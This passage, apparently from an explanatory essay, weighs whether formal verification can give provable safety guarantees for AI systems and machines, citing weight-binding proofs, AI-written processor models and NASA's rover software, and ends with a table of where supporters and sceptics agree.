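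Sceptics also doubt that anyone could know whether the proof describes the machine in front of them. A synthesiser might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and ruling that out would take repeated physical inspection. In 2024 they could add that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether the same chatbot is answering. FlashProve partly solves this problem by tying a reply to particular weights without inspecting the provider's computers. It does so for short texts and an integer version of the model, and it has no equivalent for a physical machine.

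People also disagree about how much AI will help. In 2024, sceptics accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs but expected it to help little with models and specifications before superintelligence. AlphaProof Code's agents have since written a formal model of an Arm processor and helped to draft specifications, so that expectation was too pessimistic for software. It may still hold for the physical world. Arm's engineers designed the processor and published what each instruction does, but biologists have no such document for the human body.

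A successful software proof can also leave most of a physical risk in place. NASA engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain software faults, but not a broken part or an unexpected gust of wind. About half of all missions to Mars have failed. If software caused a fifth of those failures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

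Some people therefore hope to avoid the problem by using AI only to build verified tools, instead of deploying general AI agents. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified tools but doubts that they can replace work on AI safety. He expects people to use machine learning anyway, because it will outperform hand-written software at many tasks. He also expects someone to ask a capable tool which action to take next and connect its answers to a robot. A simple loop would then turn the tool into an agent, and the proofs about the software the tool wrote don't cover the agent's actions.

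He would rather researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why. Supporters could answer that researchers have to do this to write a world model, and that writing one leaves a record others can criticise. That is a fair point, but the record would be just as useful if nobody ever completed the proof.

The two sides therefore agree about more than the word "guaranteed" suggests:

| Step upward | Supporters | Sceptics |
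|---|---|---|
| From a design to the machine code | Provable | Provable and worth doing |
| From one input to every input of a large neural network | Often unnecessary, if a checker examines each plan | Not provable at this size |
| From verified software to a physical machine | Provable with tamper-resistant hardware | Needs continual inspection |
| From the machine to its effects on people | Provable as a limit on risk, relative to a cautious world model | Open only to estimates |
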